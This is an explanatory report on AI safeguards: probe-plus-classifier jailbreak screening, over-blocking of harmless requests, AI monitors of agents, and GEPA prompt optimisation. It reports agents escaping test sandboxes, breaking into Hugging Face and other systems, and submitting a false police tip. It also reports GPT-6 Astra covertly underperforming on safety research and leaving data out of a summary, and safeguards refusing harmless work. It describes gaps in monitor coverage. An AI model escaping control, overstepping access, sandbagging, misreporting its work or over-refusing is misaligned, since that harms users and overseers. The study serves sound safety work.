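If a first check uses 1 unit of compute and passes 5% of traffic to a second check that uses 100, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, compared with 100 for running the second check on everything.

The same formula explains most of the savings that Cunningham and colleagues measured. In their first two-stage system, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything, and more than three-quarters of that went to the first check. In the final system, the first check uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth as much.

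This nearly free check is a *linear probe*. While a model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has already computed $x$, so the only extra work is the multiplication. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

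For exchanges that reach the second check, the system combines the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the classifier's (0.45). The combination did better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, probably because the probe works from different information. Panels of chatbot judges, by contrast, gain little from extra members because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

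### What the second check cannot recover

The second check never receives the exchanges that the first one clears. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 harmful exchanges and the second check catches 90% of those that reach it. With invented figures for three settings of the first check, the results would be:

| Traffic passed on | Average cost | Harmful exchanges passed on | Harmful exchanges blocked |
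|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 units | 850 | 765 |
| 5% | 6 units | 950 | 855 |
| 10% | 11 units | 980 | 882 |

The whole system's recall is the first check's recall times the second's, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so it can't exceed the recall of the weaker check. Even a perfect second check would raise the middle row only from 855 to 950 out of 1,000. Developers can catch some of the missed cases by lowering the first check's threshold for flagging, but this raises the cost.

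Google DeepMind built a similar system to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent only the cases in between to a language model. This worked at least as well as using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

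Their results also show how much a miss rate depends on the test. The probe they selected missed between 2% and 42% of harmful requests across test sets. A simpler probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. Better designs cut the 99% to about 3%, but only because the researchers had tested long prompts.

### Results for the new system

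Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
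| Two-stage, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used when it guards Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less compute, because the second classifier uses the same amount whichever model it guards.

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one in 2,000 queries, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, during which the researchers recorded what the system would have blocked. Anthropic describes these queries as harmless and reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.05% counts every refusal, including any that were justified, and the 0.38% came from a different set of rules and a small sample. Compared with the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design, refusals fell by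 only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and it took 30 hours to find. This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it is only limited evidence that the final system is better than the older design. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in that many attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty programme also missed a universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without a probe. Experts outside the programme found it with considerable effort and automated tools.

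### Deciding how much to block

How many requests are refused depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be, as well as on how good the classifier is. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, which makes a successful jailbreak more likely to unlock something harmless than something dangerous. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer.

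According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that they were mistakenly triggered by a journalist's question, "What is protein?" *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests that the safeguards disrupted, including one on graduate-level science questions in which Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93% to 56%.

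Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training examples, and retrained the classifier. Human moderators would have had to relabel the examples by hand after the rules changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Help Net Security reports that in November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust.

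Raising a classifier's threshold reduces blocks, so a fall in blocks doesn't by itself show that the classifier has improved. Anthropic says it checked that the August version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. Anthropic made a change in the other direction in June, after Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. It trained a classifier that blocked that method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

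### Why written rules suit AI labels

AI feedback is better suited to screening for weapons help than to deciding which of two answers is more helpful. The question is narrower, people have written down much of the answer in advance, and the AI doesn't need good judgement in general. A model can produce test cases that should be blocked and others that should be allowed, and testers can attack the finished classifier. The developer can also count refusals on live traffic without labelling anything.

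The advantage shrinks when a request is close to the line between legitimate and harmful use. Making a vaccine can require growing the pathogen it protects against, so the same request may come from a doctor or an attacker. In May 2026, the biology classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). It was one of five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, all five involved working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they intended harm. The correct label can therefore be uncertain even after an investigation.

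### Harmful exchanges missed in real traffic

Those five cases are known because Anthropic detected them. The refusal rate gives almost no information about the cases it missed. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier blocks 500 exchanges in total. The refusal rate is 0.05% whether the classifier caught 90 of the harmful exchanges or only 10. Reviewers could count the harmful exchanges among the 500 blocked, but they could work out how many the classifier missed only if they already knew there were 100 in total.

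Testing by outsiders measures how hard the system is to break on a few chosen questions when people are trying to break it. It also doesn't measure what share of real harmful requests gets through. Reading a random sample of unblocked exchanges would, but the sample would have to be enormous because these failures are rare in live traffic.

A partial check that takes fewer resources is to run the second classifier on a random sample of the roughly 94% of traffic that the probe clears. This would show how often the probe clears exchanges that the second classifier would block, but it would not reveal exchanges that both miss. Both learned from examples based on the same written rules, so a gap in the rules could easily cause such misses.

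## AI reviewers that check the work of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as running code, browsing websites and filling in forms, and may continue for hours without anyone watching. Any of these steps can cause harm, so screening only the user's requests and the agent's answers isn't enough. Developers therefore have AI monitors read records of what agents did, often including their written reasoning. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that monitors can recognise a conspicuous break-in. But where the most serious break-ins happened, the monitors were switched off or read only a tiny sample of the records, and monitors mostly missed an agent that quietly did poor work.

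### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents in isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on their tasks got out and shared what they found with one another. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test, and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

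OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misaligned behaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations, so their accuracy made no difference. An ordinary security alert about unusual use of credentials exposed the agents on 19 July, eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI had not connected it to its own agents.

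People at OpenAI had also seen warning signs in late May, when a team noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the evaluations resumed. An AI monitor that raised the same alarm in May might have met the same response. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, there was little time to react. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work there within 13 hours.

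### A replay and a live catch

Business Today reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also reports that the monitors flagged a real breach within 15 minutes in September.

The replay is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence. OpenAI knew what had happened and, during its investigation, had used that knowledge to make a monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is little evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. Nobody in the replay had to pick the alert out from a day's false alarms or decide whether to interrupt an expensive experiment. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company carried out the reconstruction itself, with no published independent validation,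 and gave no figures for how many incidents its monitors detect.

In September, by contrast, the monitors detected an incident OpenAI didn't yet know about. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. That would have been fast enough to prevent the July break-in, which took days to develop, but too slow for an agent ready to do damage immediately. One detection in live use also doesn't show how many other incidents the monitors missed.

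### Incidents found months later

Nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic found all three by reviewing records of past evaluation runs, of which there were more than 141,000 according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

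Anthropic reviews only a sample of some of its internal traffic. The incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. A random 0.2% sample has only about a 0.8% chance of including at least one of four runs.

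In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the best-known case. Anthropic had asked its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

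Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

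Faster review would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner, but it would not have stopped the tip, because submitting a form takes only a moment. A monitor can prevent such an action only by checking it before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The tip was neither, since the task required the model to visit real web pages and internet access was therefore expected. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A reviewer comparing the model's actions with its instructions could have read the whole record and found no violation.

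METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's safeguards in October. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR agreed but, according to Diario TI, attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. METR pointed to gaps in coverage and slow human review.

If METR is right, the risk will grow as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic says most high-risk internal use happens where its monitors run, but it publishes no percentages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining risk the monitors remove.

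### Poor work that looks like ordinary failure

Reading the record is enough to recognise break-ins and false tips, but covert underperformance is hard to recognise even then. OpenAI published a study of this problem, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, in November 2026. In August, its researchers had noticed that when they used the GPT-6 Astra model for safety research, it often abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, meant to measure sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

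OpenAI built matched pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the research affected how much of the work a model completed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says the two versions had the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Scored against a hidden rubric, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

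The monitors mostly missed the problem. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that most of the sessions researchers had noticed contained no obvious decision to underperform in the model's reasoning, and that the monitors did not flag them as misalignment. OpenAI then removed transcripts from the matched test in stages to see what accounted for the gap:

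| Transcripts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with an explicit decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those with even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that looked only for open refusals and explicit decisions to withhold help would therefore leave more than three-quarters of the gap unexplained. Looking for ethical doubts would cover most of it, but would also raise far more alerts. In employees' everyday use, Astra expressed such doubts in 7.9% of safety-related tasks, and explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests. If all the explicit cases also contained a doubt, only about one flagged transcript in 32 would include an explicit decision to withhold help. In some of the others, the model would have underperformed without stating that it had decided to,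 and in some it would have done the job properly despite its doubt, but the proportions are unknown.

Poor work is harder to flag than a forbidden action because a reviewer has to know what the agent could have done. An unauthorised internet connection breaks a rule whatever the task, but an unfinished program may only mean that the task was hard. Astra left about 84% of the items undone even when it had no apparent reason to hold back. A reviewer can't tell from a single transcript whether an agent completes 10% or 16% of items. If the graded items were independent, a test would need about 490 of them in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It would need more in practice because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

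A reviewer can sometimes catch an omission by comparing the result with the request. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A monitor with the request and the exported file could have noticed the omission. A bug that Astra could have fixed but didn't would be much harder to catch, because the monitor would have to find the fix itself.

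OpenAI found no evidence that Astra underperformed to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Many of the tasks resembled misuse, such as training a model to evade monitors, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in that training gave covert underperformance a better score than an open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause.

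OpenAI had expected trouble detecting this kind of behaviour. It wrote in Astra's September system card, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra is also more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning. That makes monitors that depend on the reasoning less useful.

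### Why a good monitor may stop only half of incidents

To stop an incident, a monitor has to read the relevant activity and recognise the problem, and someone has to act before serious harm occurs. Suppose the monitors cover the activity in which 90% of incidents occur, flag 80% of the incidents they cover, and people respond in time to 70% of those. The share of incidents stopped is

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.504$$

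or about half. The table shows how much a developer would gain by perfecting one part and leaving the others unchanged.

| Improvement | Incidents stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Full coverage | 56% |
| A monitor that flags every incident it covers | 63% |
| A timely response to every flagged incident | 72% |

In this example, improving the response helps more than making the monitor perfect. The recall and response figures are invented, but 90% coverage is realistic. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the internal coding-agent traffic that OpenAI's monitors should have reviewed may have gone unreviewed between May and July. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested OpenAI's system as it stood in July, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

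However, the monitored 90% of traffic may contain less than 90% of the incidents, because developers often turn safeguards off in evaluations of dangerous abilities to see what the model can do without them. If the unmonitored tenth of traffic contained 30% of the incidents, the system would stop only 39% of all incidents (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.70). The July incidents at both companies happened in evaluations of this kind, so this lower figure may be closer to the truth.

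### More alerts than people can check

Responding to alerts is often the hardest part of monitoring to improve because it depends on people's time. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare agent monitoring with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Many of those alerts are false, and analysts routinely miss important ones. Most alerts in agent monitoring are likely to be false too, because real incidents are rare.

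At OpenAI, false alarms already limit when people respond. Diario TI reports that, as of October, only alerts from frontier training could reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other activity went to people only during working hours, and OpenAI had switched off such notifications for internal coding agents. A 40-hour work week covers 24% of the week, but agents work at all hours, and those in the July incident first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday.

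A more sensitive monitor can reduce the number of incidents that people stop. Suppose three reviewers can check a total of 72 alerts a day. At a strict setting, the monitor flags 80% of incidents and raises 60 alerts, so the reviewers check them all. At a looser setting, it flags 90% of incidents but raises 200 alerts. If the reviewers take these in random order, they check 36% of the alerts and reach only 32% of the incidents. Ranking alerts by severity would recover much of the loss if the ranking is good.

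Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring where mistakes would do the most damage. An agent that checks loan applications needs more attention than one that summarises meetings. This would save a lot of work, but the Philadelphia case shows how hard it is to predict a task's risk, because probably no one would have rated generating examples on random web pages as high-risk.

Another solution is to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. After the July incident, OpenAI began telling responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically when nobody has dismissed the alert. An automatic pause works even if nobody responds on a Saturday night, but each false alarm interrupts real work. That may be acceptable for an evaluation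 that staff can restart on Monday. Interrupting a training run that occupies thousands of chips is much more disruptive, so developers would need a lower false-alarm rate before using automatic pauses there.

### AI review beside logs and access limits

The main argument for AI review is the volume of material to check. Anthropic's later search for models that had reached the open internet covered 481 million transcripts. At five minutes each, a person would need about 40 million hours, or roughly 20,000 working years, to read them all. Ordinary software can search records for known signs, such as a connection to a forbidden address. But a log of the Philadelphia submission would show only that an agent had sent a form, so someone or something had to read the text to learn that the agent had made up a witness.

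Even so, ordinary tools produced several of the useful results in these incidents. A credential alert led OpenAI to its escaped agents, and a spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching investigators. Such tools are cheap, don't depend on an agent's written reasoning, and can cover activity where no AI monitor is running.

Preventing attempts may achieve more than catching them. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate by more than 99%, whereas the monitoring system in the example above stops about half of attempts. The result comes from one type of evaluation, designed with the incident in mind, so the benefit could be much smaller elsewhere. Developers also can't use a safeguard in a test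 meant to show what the model does without it.

Access limits can work even if nobody recognises the danger in time. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which would have prevented the false tip. But limits can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents got past theirs by exploiting previously unknown flaws and Anthropic's test environment was online by mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits alone are enough only if developers can predict how agents will fail, and that monitoring is needed for the failures they can't predict. Limits and monitoring back each other up best if they don't share a weakness, for example if the monitor runs on a system that the agent can't reach.

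Logs and access limits would not have exposed Astra's poor safety research, because an agent can abandon a working solution without any forbidden access. Researchers became suspicious when a different model made quick progress on a task that had been stuck for days. Developers could repeat that comparison deliberately by giving a sample of important tasks to two models and having a person investigate large differences. This would roughly double the cost of those tasks, and it would fail if both models held back in the same way.

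## AI feedback that decides which changes to keep

Developers also use AI feedback to choose between versions of a system. An AI proposes a change, a test scores the new version, and an AI reads what went wrong and proposes another change. The developer keeps whichever version scores best. This loop can produce improvements quickly and cheaply. But the winning version's score usually overstates its quality, because it won partly by luck, and it may also have won by exploiting a fault in the scoring.

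### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, apply this loop to prompts, the written instructions that tell a language model how to do a task. GEPA leaves the model's weights alone. It starts from a short prompt and works as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, and the system attempts three training tasks with it.
2. Scoring software returns a score for each attempt and, where possible, a reason, such as which documents a search missed.
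3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of the attempts and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. The system attempts the same three tasks again. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

One of the systems answered questions by searching for documents in two rounds. Its original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

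GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that are the best so far on at least one validation task. This keeps a prompt that has solved an unusual problem available for revision, even if another prompt has a better average. On four tasks, this method raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

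Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights using only the scores. GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each task, while GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
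| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA's average lead over reinforcement learning was about 6 points, and nearly all of it came from the first two tasks. Its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than one question out of roughly 123, and reinforcement learning did better on AIME. GEPA's maths results were probably weaker because a written instruction can fix a poor search strategy more easily than it can make a model better at maths. GEPA raised AIME scores by 10 points on a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, but the researchers had no reinforcement learning result for that model.

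For most of these tasks, an AI wrote the critique but did not decide the score. The maths problems had known answers, the search tasks had lists of the correct documents, and software checked whether answers followed the instructions. Only PUPA used a less clear-cut score, which combined answer quality and leaked information. The results are therefore good evidence that an AI can work out why a system failed, but little evidence on whether an AI should decide which version is better. A wrong diagnosis does limited harm in GEPA, because a prompt based on it will usually score badly and be dropped.

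### Later tests and use in products

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 unseen maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to output only its final answer, which also made it about 30% faster. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how much the gain varies between runs.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested GEPA on a newer small model. GEPA raised the model's score by about 19 points at sorting questions by type (TREC) and by 1 to 2 points at sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77). It made no difference on school maths (GSM8K), where the model already scored 95%. When GEPA started from the best prompt it had already found, it added 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. GEPA therefore seems most useful when the original prompt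 is poor.

Companies also use GEPA in products, although the public accounts come from its developers and users. GEPA's *Use Cases* lists customer-support agents at the bank Nubank. It also describes a team that used GEPA to improve a judge's prompt against about 2,000 human labels, then used the judge to filter training data for a new model. Decagon's *Optimizing GEPA for production* describes tuning a model that judges conversations in a live product. In the last two cases, the system being improved itself gives AI feedback.

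### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a developer scores 50 equally good prompts, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Some prompts will happen to get test items that suit them. The developer picks the highest score, which will on average be about 4.5 points too high, even though the scoring favours no prompt in particular. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. For $K$ equally good candidates, the expected overstatement is

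$$\kappa_K \times e$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the random error and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 2.65 for 150. Trying more candidates makes the problem worse, but only slowly.

If the candidates really do differ, choosing the top one still helps. When their true quality has standard deviation $s$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is, on average,

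$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

so if quality varies as much as the error does, half of the lead is real.

The size of the error depends mostly on how many items the developer tests. A version that succeeds on 70% of tasks has a random error of about 11 points when tested on 16 tasks, and about 3 points on 256. Hu and Tang compared the gains implied by GEPA's validation scores with the gains on 600 items that GEPA never used. With 16 validation items, the results were:

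| Test | Gain on the validation items | Gain on unused items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 items, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. All three tests have fixed correct answers, so judging errors did not contribute to the inflation. A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run would probably increase the inflation.

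GEPA still found a better prompt despite the inflated score. On TREC, its real gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation items, because a smaller set leaves more of the budget for trying new prompts. Inflated scores are more dangerous when there is little left to improve. Hu and Tang also ran a simpler loop in which a model rewrote its own instructions. When they started from a competent instruction and used 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.

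Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but none reliably improved the final result. Scoring the original and final versions on 64 items that the loop had never used did help, removing the average bias in the reported gain and cutting its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth of what a loop with 16 items requires. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

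### Inflation when AI judges decide the score

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimize the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. AI judges checked whether each source was relevant and supported the claim, and a wrong answer set the score to zero. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks but by 0.079 on 500 tasks about topics GEPA had not used. Two more runs also produced real gains, but smaller ones than the validation scores suggested (0.130 instead of 0.290, and 0.112 instead of 0.147).

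Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. The instructions that Agrawal and colleagues gave their rewriting model help explain this, since they ask it to include niche facts about the task. The memorised answers could hardly have inflated the validation score, because the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks. Even on the training questions, the prompt gained only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the inflation came from choosing the best of a few prompts on 24 tasks with noisy judges.

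GEPA's prompts gained 0.075 on unseen tasks when the feedback included separate written comments on each part of the score, but lost 0.021 when it was a single overall number. The comparison used only two runs of each kind, so it suggests but doesn't establish that an AI's explanation of a failure is more useful than its score alone.

### When a change exploits the judge

Testing on fresh items corrects for luck, but it cannot reveal an error that the judge makes on every item. Suppose a judge overrates long answers and a new prompt makes the answers longer. The new version will score higher on both the validation items and fresh ones. Rescoring it repeatedly with the same judge will make this false gain look more certain.

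A search can exploit a fault without being given any information about it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered a model's accuracy without contradicting the task. The winning prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths fell from 76% to 10%, because it ended most responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer. GEPA found this quirk without being told about it, and a search that maximises a judge's score could find the judge's quirks in the same way.

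The same arithmetic as before shows how luck and bias combine. Suppose 50 candidates vary in true quality by 1 point (one standard deviation), and the amount by which the judge overrates them also varies by 1 point. If these are independent of each other and of the random error, the winner's average lead over a typical candidate breaks down like this:

| | Random error of 2 points | Random error of 0.5 points |
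|---|---|---|
| Apparent lead | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Part due to luck | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Part due to the judge's bias | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Real lead | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Lead on fresh items with the same judge | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The second column uses 16 times as many test items as the first. With more items, the developer chooses a better candidate, but also one that benefits more from the judge's bias. In both columns, testing the chosen candidate on fresh items removes the effect of luck, but the measured lead is still twice the real one.

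Lumer and colleagues' 500 unseen tasks have this limitation because the same judges scored them. The researchers ran two checks, which were encouraging but small. In the first, a judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored 12 tasks. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on which judges scored the tasks. In the second, one of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the verdicts. The original judge of factual support agreed with 80% of these labels (kappa 0.60), and seven of its nine mistakes were too lenient, typically because it accepted a source that was on the right topic but did not support the claim.

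### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In a 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents run the loop on models' weights instead of their prompts. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, retrained small open models with known faults. The ten faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, power seeking, privacy violations, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, exploiting flawed measures of success, and concealing uncertainty.

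Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, then wrote a short description of a training method and the code for it. An AI monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and separate software scored it on three to five public benchmarks, some graded by fixed rules and others by AI judges. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

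The researchers measured success by the share of the *safety gap* closed on each benchmark:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the percentages it closed on each benchmark. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. This made it hard to win by exploiting the peculiarities of a single benchmark.

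According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The researchers excluded methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but this check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, so the methods probably made the model worse at following instructions while improving its safety.

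### The comparison with human researchers

The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. In total, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

This comparison is uneven, mainly because people submitted a written plan and never saw its score, so they could not revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results. This difference mattered more because of the check on general abilities, which left no human idea with a score above zero on three of the seven faults. An agent with the same result could have adjusted its method and tried again.

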